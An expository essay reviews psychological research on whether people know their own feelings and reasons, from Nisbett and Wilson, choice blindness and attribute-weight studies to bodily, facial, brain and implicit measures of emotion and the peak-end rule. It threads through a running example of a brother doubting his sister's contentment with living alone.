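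The stocking experiment itself depends on shoppers knowing which pair they thought best, since the researchers had only their word for it. If those reports had been worthless, there would have been no position effect to explain. The same is true of an experiment with a teacher who was warm in one filmed interview and cold in another. Students who saw the cold version liked him less and also disliked his accent and appearance. They said his accent and appearance had made them like him less, which had the causes backwards. Nisbett and Wilson could show this only by trusting the students' ratings of how much they liked him.

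So the woman could be wrong about why she is content and still be right when she says she is. She might credit the quiet when her cheerfulness really comes from a neighbour who looks in most evenings.

The mistake could still lead her to choose badly, just as mistaking what a feeling is about could. She is living with only one of the options she is ranking, so she has to predict how she would feel living with the others, and people who misunderstand what makes them content probably predict this less accurately. This gives her brother a reason to question her prediction about life with a flatmate, but it's just as possible that she underestimates how much she would hate it.

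### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson raise some of the objections themselves. They admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's explanations. They also admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And a factor that the researchers varied may have been only one of several causes. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it could have been right, even if he would not have thought of it without the words "ocean" and "moon".

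Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. According to the summary on PhilArchive, they argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causality incorrectly, stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute, and used inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job application experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. Each correlation in that experiment compares just five averages, one for each fact about the candidate, and these can hide differences between readers. If the coffee made some readers like the candidate more and others like her less, they could all have reported its effect on them correctly even though the average effect was close to zero.

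The task was also hard for the readers because each of them saw only one version of the application. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never found out how she would have rated the same candidate without it, whereas the researchers could compare two groups. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mocks researchers who set people this task and then conclude that people do not understand themselves. John Adair and Barry Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, add that the original review was selective and that the results could reflect what participants thought the researchers expected of them.

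Peter White called his 1980 paper a "refutation" of Nisbett and Wilson, and published a review of the subject ten years after their article. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* says that a ten-year review, evidently White's, questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a mental "process" and argued that it is hard to design an unambiguous test of whether people can observe one. It also notes that Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

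Adriana Renero (2025), in *Telling Just What We Know*, argues that people who cite the stocking case against introspection misunderstand what introspection is for. She holds that its target is the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing two pairs, hesitating and settling on one, without knowing that their order on the table had influenced her. Renero also objects that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. The interviewers questioned shoppers after they had chosen, and a "why" question prompts people to reason.

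She seems to be right that the experiment shows little about whether people can observe themselves deciding. But her argument doesn't make the shoppers' explanations any more accurate. If a shopper says she chose a pair for its weave, and the pair beside it has the same weave, her explanation is wrong or at least badly incomplete, whatever she noticed while choosing.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

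In the stocking experiment, the researchers could show that the group was wrong but not which individuals were. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who were wrong. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and chose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the other face instead.

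Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers told everyone about the trick and let those who thought they had noticed something pick out the faces they suspected. Including these, participants detected at most 26 percent of the swaps. They did slightly better when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would notice such a trick.

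Participants who missed a swap usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked the other woman's dark hair, which could not have been why he chose as he did. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, even though the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

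Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which ordinary explanations are also mostly confabulation. The similarity shows that a listener cannot tell a true explanation from a false one by how sure the speaker sounds, but it doesn't show how many ordinary explanations are false.

Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two samples, and the researchers secretly switched the contents before the shoppers tried their choice again and explained it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

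These choices hardly matter to the people making them, whereas a woman who has chosen to live alone would certainly notice if she came home to a flatmate. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. In a later chapter, *Preference Change through Choice* (2012), Johansson, Hall and Chater accept that no psychologist's trick could shift some preferences, such as not wanting to be sentenced to death.

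### Can a false belief about a choice change the preference?

If people can defend a choice they didn't make, they may also come to prefer it, but this is hard to test. In many earlier experiments, people rated some objects, chose between two of them, and then rated the objects again. Their ratings of the chosen object tended to rise and those of the rejected one to fall, so researchers concluded that choosing had changed the preference. Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern appears even when people give both ratings before they choose, when the choice cannot have caused it. This can happen because ratings are noisy, and someone who already prefers one object is likely both to choose it and to rate it higher the second time.

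A card trick gets around this problem, because the experimenter decides which face people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between 15 pairs of faces, and for three of the pairs secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People then chose between the same pairs again, with no swaps. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, 57 percent of the time after a swap, and 44 percent of the time after a swap they had not detected.

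Their ratings changed too. Immediately after a choice with no swap, people rated the chosen face about 1.5 points higher than the other on a 10-point scale. After a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen 0.35 points lower than the other. By the end of the session they rated it higher again, but only by 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 points when there had been no swap.

People who missed a swap were wrong about what they had chosen a moment earlier, but they may have come to like the face in their hand by the time they said they did. At least for strangers' faces, what people say about a preference can partly create it. The brother should be careful, because if he keeps telling his sister that she chose to live alone for want of anything better, she might come to believe him and feel that way about it.

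### Does a better interview help?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people explain their choices badly because they are asked "why". They repeated the face experiment with 30 students and let them take as long as they liked to choose. As in the original, each student received three wrong photographs. For one of these, the interviewer left the photograph face down and first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the choice. She asked the student to hear her question and see the two pictures again, and then to describe what happened next, but she never asked why. If a student said he had looked at the eyes, she asked how he had looked at them and whether he had also seen the rest of the face.

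Students detected 80 percent of the swaps that followed such an interview and 33 percent of the others. Longer looking does not explain the difference, because the students had chosen slightly faster on average in the trials with an interview. The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who didn't know, but decided that this would change the conditions of the card trick. They argue that the transcripts show the interviewer never hinted at what the chosen face looked like, but her manner could still have suggested that something was coming.

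The result also has a simpler explanation. A student can spot a swap just by remembering the face he chose, and spending half an hour recalling a face probably fixes it in memory. Remembering the face would not show that he knows why he chose it. The interviews did produce much richer accounts, averaging 2,900 words against 208. One student described keeping the first face in mind and laying it over the second like tracing paper, but nobody could independently check whether he had done this.

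### When people know what they go by

To check someone's account of a choice, a researcher needs to find out how the person chose without asking them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by having people make the same kind of choice many times. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers.

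In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described the homes by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. In another study, participants chose between real films based on features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it.

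The analysis starts from a standard model in which a person gives each feature a weight, between −1 and 1, for how much it matters to her. The value of a home is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

value = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (w₉ × x₉)

Here each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the home's score on that feature, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her, and one that scores 0.5 and 1.0 is worth 0.575, so she should pick the first. The researchers worked backward from each person's 100 choices to find the weights that best accounted for them.

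Not everybody adds things up like this, so the researchers also fitted models of three common shortcuts: going by a single feature, counting every relevant feature equally, and noting only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. Only 40 percent of these participants used the full calculation, which earlier research had assumed everyone used.

After the last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature. Morris and colleagues calculated, for each person, the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average guess of 0.32.

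The figures for homes somewhat overstate how well people know their reasons, because about half of the participants in those studies relied on a single feature and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. But when Morris and colleagues excluded these people, the averages fell only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and to 0.52 for films, where single-feature choosers made up just 15 percent of the sample.

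Participants knew less about how they had combined the features. Only 35 and 36 percent of those choosing homes, and 47 percent of those choosing films, correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used. Guessing would have produced about 17 percent. The experts were right on this point, having predicted 36 percent for homes.

### The comparison with paid observers

The participants might have worked out their weights afterwards from the choices they remembered. To test this, the researchers showed each observer all the choices one earlier participant had made and asked the observer to report that person's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original participants, the observers were offered a bonus for accuracy.

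The observers' reported weights correlated less closely with the fitted weights than the choosers' did, at about 0.63 versus 0.80 for homes and about 0.32 versus 0.57 for films. This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, because their observers read only a summary of the situation, whereas these had seen everything the person did. Nisbett and Wilson had noticed that stockbrokers could partly report how they weighed the facts about a company, and attributed this to rules that stockbrokers learn in training. Shared rules like these should have helped the observers here just as much.

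Choosers could have had other private information, such as memories of flats they had rented before. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much of their advantage over observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers also did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. The researchers think direct introspection is the most plausible explanation, though they say they have not proved it.

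People know their own weights better than someone who has watched them make 100 choices, and for the brother, this matters more than how they know them. He has watched his sister make only one or two decisions about where to live. But he knows her much better than the observers knew the strangers they were paired with, and whether that makes relatives good judges of a person's preferences is a separate question.

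### Differences between individuals

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Part of this spread is noise, because a correlation across only nine features is a rough measure of one person's accuracy. The researchers also looked at other explanations, including how well the model fitted a person's choices and whether that person had understood the questions, but together these accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation.

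People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else, and neither were those who did better on tests of reasoning or attention. So the brother can't reliably judge how well his sister understands her choices from how confident or hesitant she is, or from how thoughtful she generally seems.

Morris and colleagues' results are compatible with the stocking experiment. In their studies, everything that was supposed to matter appeared in a table, and the questions afterwards listed the same nine features, so nobody had to discover that an influence existed. In the shop, the order of the stockings on the table influenced people's choices, and nobody would think of that as a feature of a stocking. People may know quite well how much they care about the things they are considering and still miss an influence that they would not count as a reason. Morris and colleagues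 suggest testing this by adding subtle visual cues known to affect choices and seeing whether people can report how their choices changed.

They also warn that people rarely see their options laid out in a table when they make real decisions, and that the weights they give to features of imaginary homes may differ from those they use when signing a lease. The woman chose her flat once, over weeks, with her own money. She probably knows whether privacy or rent mattered more to her, but she is less likely to know whether she would have chosen differently if she had seen the shared house last, or if her brother had been less keen on the flat.

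## Can a feeling be measured without asking the person?

The brother needs a measure to compare with his sister's words if he is to show that she feels something other than what she says. Researchers have tried heart rate, sweating, facial movements, brain activity and how fast people respond in computer tests. A good measure of loneliness would change whenever she was lonely, and would not change in the same way when she was tired, bored or excited. It would also have to work for her in her own flat, not only for volunteers in a laboratory.

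Most of the research is about short, strong emotions such as fear, anger and disgust. Loneliness is often milder and can last for months, so it is probably harder to detect.

### Heart rate and sweating

Many researchers have expected each emotion to have its own pattern of bodily changes. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) calls this the fingerprint hypothesis. Two prints from the same finger differ slightly but are similar enough to identify one person. Likewise, heart rate, breathing and sweating might vary between episodes of anger and still differ recognisably from the pattern in fear. Alternatively, the body might prepare for whatever the person is about to do, in which case someone who shouts in anger would have a different pattern from someone who freezes in anger.

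Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults to compare these hypotheses. Emotions clearly affected the body, since about 59 percent of the bodily measures rose on average. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Studies of the same emotion also disagreed, often by more than chance would explain. The method used to cause the emotion, such as films or imagination, accounted for little of the disagreement.

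In *Variation is the norm*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives an example from research on rats. When a rat hears a tone that it has learned to associate with a shock, it usually freezes and its heart speeds up. If someone is holding the rat still when the tone sounds, its heart slows down instead. The rat has learned to expect the shock in both cases.

Barrett is also a senior member of the team behind the meta-analysis, and its results favour her own theory of emotion. There is some evidence on the other side. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, a study of healthy older adults watching short films, reports bodily states that occurred more often during some emotional films than others. However, everyone watched the films in the same order, so tiredness or habit may have contributed.

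Some bodily signals do track broader features of a feeling. According to the meta-analysis *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and pupil size mostly follow how worked up someone is, while heart rate and facial muscle activity depend more on whether the feeling is pleasant. So a rise in the woman's skin conductance could mean she was upset or enjoying a thriller.

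### When the same emotion has different bodily signs

Even for fear, the link between bodily responses and reported fear depends on what the person is afraid of. In *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues showed students 36 first-person videos, each 20 seconds long. A third involved heights, a third spiders and a third other people. Each set ranged from mild to frightening, such as from walking down stairs to walking along the edge of a cliff, or from passing pedestrians to facing three police interrogators. The students rated their fear after every video. The researchers had usable skin recordings from 95 students and heart recordings from 93.

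The table gives the range that probably contains the true strength of each link. A value of 0.4 means that when the bodily measure was one standard deviation higher, reported fear was 0.4 standard deviations higher. Zero means no link.

| Videos | Rate of skin responses | Time between heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Heights | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Spiders | 0.03 to 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Other people | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |

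Skin responses were moderately informative about fear of heights and almost useless for fear of other people. Contrary to what most people would expect, students' hearts seem to have beaten slightly more slowly, with a longer time between beats, during the videos of heights that frightened them more.

McVeigh and colleagues also compared seven statistical models of these links. The best one allowed the link to differ between situations, and between people within each situation. Models with the same link for everybody in every situation did much worse. Someone who used a fear detector calibrated on videos of cliffs to find out who was afraid of strangers would be close to guessing. Loneliness probably has more in common with the social videos than with the cliffs, so a brother with a heart monitor would probably have trouble detecting it.

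### Faces

Schwitzgebel thought his wife could read his anger from his face better than he could find it by introspection. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether people usually make the expected face for each of six common emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. The best summary it cites covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected face appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the intensity of the expression correlated at .31 with the measure of emotion. For individual emotions, the correlations ranged from .06 to .45.

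In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found similar figures. The average effect size for how often an emotion and its predicted expression occurred together was .13 when they counted only complete expressions and .23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the intensity of the reported emotion was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

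A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is about one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that including some relevant studies that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out would have made the association larger.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, and a psychologist could build a theory on it. But squaring it gives .09, so facial expression accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in reported emotion, which is far too little to justify overruling someone's account of how she feels.

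To judge from a sad face whether his sister is sad, the brother would also need to know how often she looks sad when she isn't. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies do not report this. Suppose he sees her on 200 evenings, she is sad on half of them, and she looks sad on 22 of the sad evenings. If she also looks sad on 5 of the other evenings, there is an 81 percent chance that she is sad when she looks sad (22 out of 27). If she looks sad on 20 of the others, because that is how she looks when she concentrates, the chance is only 52 percent. In either case, not seeing a sad face tells him very little, because she is sad on 45 to 49 percent of the evenings when she doesn't look sad.

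People can also produce expressions on purpose. They can make a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, when they are not happy. Psychologists once regarded this smile as a sign of genuine happiness. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors' faces varied a good deal when they portrayed emotions in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

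Faces may still contain more information than the six traditional expressions suggest. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to analyse 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to things they were shown. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the feelings people reported. Schwitzgebel's wife also had years of practice reading his face, so she could be good at it even if nobody can read strangers reliably.

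Companies sell software that they say can recognise emotions. It can code facial movements quite well. Barrett and colleagues report over 90 percent agreement with human experts for posed, well-lit faces, falling below 83 percent for everyday images in a 2017 competition. Newer systems are probably better, but detecting a frown more accurately doesn't reveal what the frown means. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. In the preamble, the legislators say that the scientific basis is doubtful because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. They list the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited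 generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues found in the research. They also say that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, who could be treated unfairly as a result.

### Brain scans

A brain scan that shows activity in the amygdala is not enough to establish that a person is afraid, although news reports sometimes treat it as proof. Reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental state is called *reverse inference*. It would be sound here if the amygdala became active only in fear. But according to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, the amygdala is involved in fear, and another region, the insula, in disgust, but neither region is necessary or sufficient for the feeling.

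Suppose researchers scan a man at 100 moments, and he is afraid during 20 of them. His amygdala is active in 80 percent of the moments when he is afraid and 40 percent of the rest, which makes 16 active moments with fear and 32 without. If the researchers conclude that he is afraid whenever his amygdala is active, they will be wrong two times out of three, even though fear doubles the chance of activity.

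More recent studies look for patterns across the whole brain instead of in one region, and they often find ones that separate anger, sadness and fear in their own data. Barrett and colleagues object that different studies find different patterns for the same emotion. They allow that the patterns may vary systematically with context, or that current instruments may not be sensitive enough to detect what episodes of the same emotion have in common. A better scanner might help, but so far a scan cannot show that a woman who says she is content is actually lonely.

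### Sexual arousal, wanting and consent

Sexual arousal is a useful test because it has an unusually specific bodily measure. Genital blood flow changes mainly in response to sexual material, whereas heart rate rises for many reasons. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch or listen to sexual material while a device records their genital response, and they rate how aroused they feel.

Across 132 laboratory studies published between 1969 and 2007, covering 2,505 women and 1,918 men, the average correlation between genital response and reported arousal was .66 for men and .26 for women. The size of this difference depends on how researchers measure it, so it doesn't by itself show that women often don't know, or don't admit, when they are aroused. In the 13 studies that tested both sexes under similar conditions, the correlation was .44 for women and .66 for men. When researchers measured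 women's response by temperature rather than by reflected light, the average was .55 instead of .27, though only 97 women took part in the temperature studies. In the few studies that used varied sexual material, the correlations were .49 for women and .60 for men, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Newer results also show a smaller difference between women and men. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* found that the correlation between genital and self-reported arousal was .43 in women attracted to men and .57 in men attracted to women.

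The correlation between genital response and reported arousal can be low even when the two rarely disagree. If a woman shows no genital response to any of the films and reports no arousal, the two measures match every time, but neither varies, so no correlation can be calculated. People who pay more attention to their bodies do not always show a closer match. *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire* found a significant link between genital response and reported arousal only among women who scored lower on a scale of how much they listen to their bodies for insight.

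Even if genital response matched felt arousal perfectly, measuring it would not show what someone wants. The body can respond to sexual material that a person finds unpleasant, and some women in these studies responded physically without reporting any arousal. A person can also feel aroused and not want sex, because she doesn't trust the other person, has a partner, or would rather go home. Whether she wants sex, like any other preference, depends on these things as well as on arousal.

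Consent differs from desire because a person gives it to someone else. A woman can want sex and still refuse it, and her blood flow would not make the refusal insincere. A bodily response during an assault is not consent, nor is it evidence that the victim secretly wanted it. On Moran's account, a woman who says no is making a decision, which a bodily measurement cannot refute.

### Implicit association tests

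Psychologists have also tried to measure attitudes by how quickly people respond. In an implicit association test (IAT), a person sorts words and pictures as fast as possible using two keys. For part of the test, she might press one key for Black faces and unpleasant words and the other for white faces and pleasant words. Then the pairings switch, so that Black faces share a key with pleasant words. If she is faster with the first arrangement, her score indicates that she associates Black people more closely with unpleasant things, whatever she says about her attitudes.

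Scores are not very stable. When people take the same test twice, their two scores typically correlate at about .5. That limits how closely the test can agree with anything else, because random error pulls correlations down. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test × reliability of report)

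If the test has a reliability of .5, the questionnaire has a reliability of .8 and the two correlate at .30, the correlation corrected for measurement error is about .47. So part of the apparent difference between people's hidden and stated attitudes can be noise in the test. The correction can also be too large, since attitudes may have changed between the two sittings.

IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly, with average correlations between about .1 and .3 in the main meta-analyses. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the test, argues that stated and implicit racial attitudes are highly correlated once error is removed. The psychology blog Replication Index defends his argument and adds that people's own reports often predict their behaviour better than whatever the IAT measures that those reports don't. If this is right, the test gives little reason to believe in a hidden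 attitude that contradicts the stated one.

Low agreement would not show that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five IATs, each comparing two social groups, before taking them, and people predicted the pattern of their scores well. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications and found an average correlation within each person of .56, after correction, between predicted and actual scores. The correlation was .61 in laboratories and .37 online. The predictions also seemed to reflect more than general knowledge of which groups people tend to favour.

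People can mainly predict the order of their own scores. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same people underestimated and mislabeled their scores, and that many people are surprised by their results. Someone might know that she reacts more warmly to one group than another, but not that the test will classify the difference as a "strong preference".

People may also base these predictions on what they know about their stated attitudes. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* describes experiments in which researchers gave people new attitudes, sometimes in ways that made their stated and implicit attitudes conflict. On average, people's predictions of their implicit attitudes followed their stated ones. The link between prediction and test result was .38 when the two attitudes agreed and .11 when they differed. This favours the brother somewhat, since people seem to be least aware of an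 implicit attitude when it conflicts with what they say.

An implicit attitude, though, is a mental association, not a feeling or a preference. If the woman took a test that paired living alone with unpleasant words, a high score would show that she easily associates the two. She could have picked up that association from novels and her brother. IAT scores agree less with stated attitudes among people who are more eager not to appear prejudiced, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from what people are willing to say.

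### Which side is wrong?

All these measures face the validation problem that Goldman raised. To learn whether a fast heartbeat indicates fear, researchers usually have to ask people whether they were afraid. Otherwise they rely on observers, or decide for themselves that a snake or an electric shock must have been frightening. Barrett and colleagues point out that no objective measure can yet identify any emotion reliably enough to replace these judgements. So when researchers call a measure accurate, they usually mean that it agrees with one of these judgements.

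Computer analysis of brain and body data has the same problem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes the usual procedure. Scientists begin with categories such as anger and fear, choose films or music that they expect to produce clear examples of each, and train a program to find patterns that separate them. If they were wrong about what a film made people feel, the program learns from mislabeled data.

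Suppose a researcher adjusts a loneliness detector until it agrees with volunteers' reports 80 percent of the time. The detector then indicates that a man's sister is lonely, although she says she isn't. She might be wrong, but the detector disagrees with one report in five, and the researcher counted every such disagreement as the detector's error when building it. The 80 percent figure therefore gives her brother no reason to think the error is hers this time.

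A measure can become better than the reports it was based on. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched how warm things felt. Today nobody would trust a hand that has just been in cold water over a thermometer, because different kinds of thermometer agree closely with each other and physics explains why the hand is wrong.

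Measures of feelings could improve in a similar way. If people make random errors when they report their feelings, a detector fitted to thousands of reports would average out many of those errors and might be more accurate than a single report. But this would not remove an error that most people share. If people living alone generally said they were more content than they were, a detector fitted to their reports would also overstate their contentment. The brother's newspaper described this kind of error, so he would need a measure that researchers had validated in some other way.

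### When a mismatch counts against the report

A mismatch is stronger evidence when several independent measures show it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 women who say they are content living alone are actually lonely, and that a measure is positive for 60 percent of the lonely women and 30 percent of the others. It will be positive for 12 women who are lonely and 24 who are not, so a woman with a positive result has a one in three chance of being lonely. If three such measures are independent and all positive, her chance rises to two in three.

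The measures have to be independent, meaning they don't go wrong for the same reason. Coffee can raise both heart rate and sweating, so those two might count as little more than one measure. The brother also has to include the measures that contradict his view. If he tries ten measures on a perfectly content woman, he should expect about three to come out positive by chance.

A person's report is weaker evidence when they have a motive to conceal what they feel. A pilot whose licence depends on being calm has a reason to deny panic, just as the woman may have a reason to deny loneliness. If such a motive meant that 40 percent of women who said they were content were really lonely, three positive results would raise the figure to about 84 percent. But the motive alone proves little, because a contented woman would also want her brother to stop asking.

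The measure and the report must also cover the same feeling over the same period. A tense face on Sunday evening doesn't contradict "I've been content this year", and a fast pulse doesn't contradict "I'm not lonely" unless there is good reason to think that the person's pulse rises with loneliness. Repeated mood ratings are better matched to particular moments, but they still depend on asking the person.

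Because bodily signs vary so much between people and situations, the most useful measure would probably be calibrated on the woman herself. She could wear a heart monitor for a few months and record when she felt lonely, and a researcher could look for a pattern that predicted those records. If the pattern later appeared on an evening when she said she wasn't lonely but had a reason to hide it, the mismatch would be worth taking seriously. But to find the pattern, the researcher would have to trust most of her earlier reports.

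## When remembered and momentary feelings differ, which predicts what people want?

Even if we can measure loneliness only by asking about it, we can ask in more than one way. The woman who lives alone could rate her mood whenever her phone prompts her, or she could say at the end of the month how she had felt. A rating made during the feeling is a *momentary report*, and one made later from memory is a *remembered feeling*. The two often differ, and people's wish to repeat an experience seems to follow their memory of it more closely than their momentary reports. Her brother might therefore be wrong to assume that her momentary reports show what she really wants.

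Psychologists collect momentary reports by *experience sampling*. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used it with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. An app or email prompted them at four or five random times a day for four weeks, and they rated statements such as "I feel happy" from 1 to 6. Afterwards they rated their happiness again from memory.

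With this method, people don't have to remember dozens of moments and average them, but it misses the moments when they don't answer. In the largest sample, people answered on average about 66 of roughly 112 prompts. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* points out that rating oneself repeatedly may also cause biases. So when the average of someone's momentary reports differs from what they remember feeling, the memory isn't always wrong.

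People in this study remembered being happier, but also more anxious and more stressed, than their momentary ratings indicated. A brother who compared his sister's memories with her phone ratings might find that she had overstated both her contentment and her loneliness.

### Filling the gaps in memory

Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, attribute the differences between remembered and momentary feelings to the information people can use when they answer. Someone who feels sad now can report the sadness directly. She can't store the feeling, so to report it later she has to reconstruct it from other things she knows.

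*Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* proposes that people use the most specific knowledge available. It lists four kinds, from most to least specific: the current feeling, memories of particular moments, beliefs about how a type of situation usually feels, and beliefs about oneself or one's group. If the woman can remember last Sunday evening, she can work out how she felt from what happened. If someone asks about the past two years, she may rely on beliefs such as "I'm an independent person" or "people who live alone get lonely".

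The time people take to answer gives some support to this account. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe earlier experiments in which people took longer to rate their emotions over longer periods, but only up to a few weeks. Beyond that they became slightly faster, as if they had stopped searching for particular moments and were consulting a general belief. In Robinson and Barrett's own three studies, with 69, 37 and 44 students, quick ratings of emotions over long periods matched the students' self-esteem more closely than slow ones did. Ratings of how students felt at that moment did not show this pattern.

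Beliefs about a group can also affect these answers. In *Are Women the More Emotional Sex?* (Barrett, Robin and colleagues, 1998), men and women described their emotions in general and then made momentary ratings for a week. Women described themselves in general as more intensely emotional than men did, but the averages of the momentary ratings did not differ by sex. One explanation is that people who can't recall enough particular moments rely on the stereotype that women are more emotional.

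Another possible explanation is that women reconstruct past emotions in more detail than men, without relying on a stereotype. In Feldman Barrett, Lane and colleagues' *Sex Differences in Emotional Awareness*, people from seven samples described how they and someone else would feel in imagined situations, such as a friend winning a prize they had both worked for. Women described emotions in finer detail, by about 0.6 standard deviations. We cannot tell from the 1998 comparison which explanation is right. Either way, asking people what they are generally like can reveal a difference between groups that does not appear in their average momentary ratings.

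General descriptions can still be informative. Among Scharbert and colleagues' participants, answers to "In general, I feel happy" correlated at .68 with the average of their momentary ratings. Answers to "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" correlated at only .58, though fewer people answered that question. The correlation was highest, at .74, when the researchers asked people to estimate their average rating. If the brother wants to know how his sister's month felt on average, he should ask her to estimate that average.

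### The peak and the end

People can also misremember a feeling because they give some moments more weight than others. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and mostly ignore how long the episode lasted.

In one early experiment, people read discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that somebody had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first, so its total is higher (19 against 15), but the average of its peak and end is lower (6 against 8).

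Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this could lead people to choose more pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers had told the students at the start to expect three trials, and before the third asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat.

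Twenty-two of the 32 (69 percent) chose the longer trial. Of the 21 who had clearly felt the pain ease at the end, 17 chose it, compared with five of the 11 who had noticed little or no improvement. In a second experiment without momentary ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so rating the pain as it happened did not cause the effect.

Most students also said, wrongly, that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. They generally knew it had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anybody would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They call choosing the longer trial a mistake, though they admit it is hard to say which of the two preferences should count.

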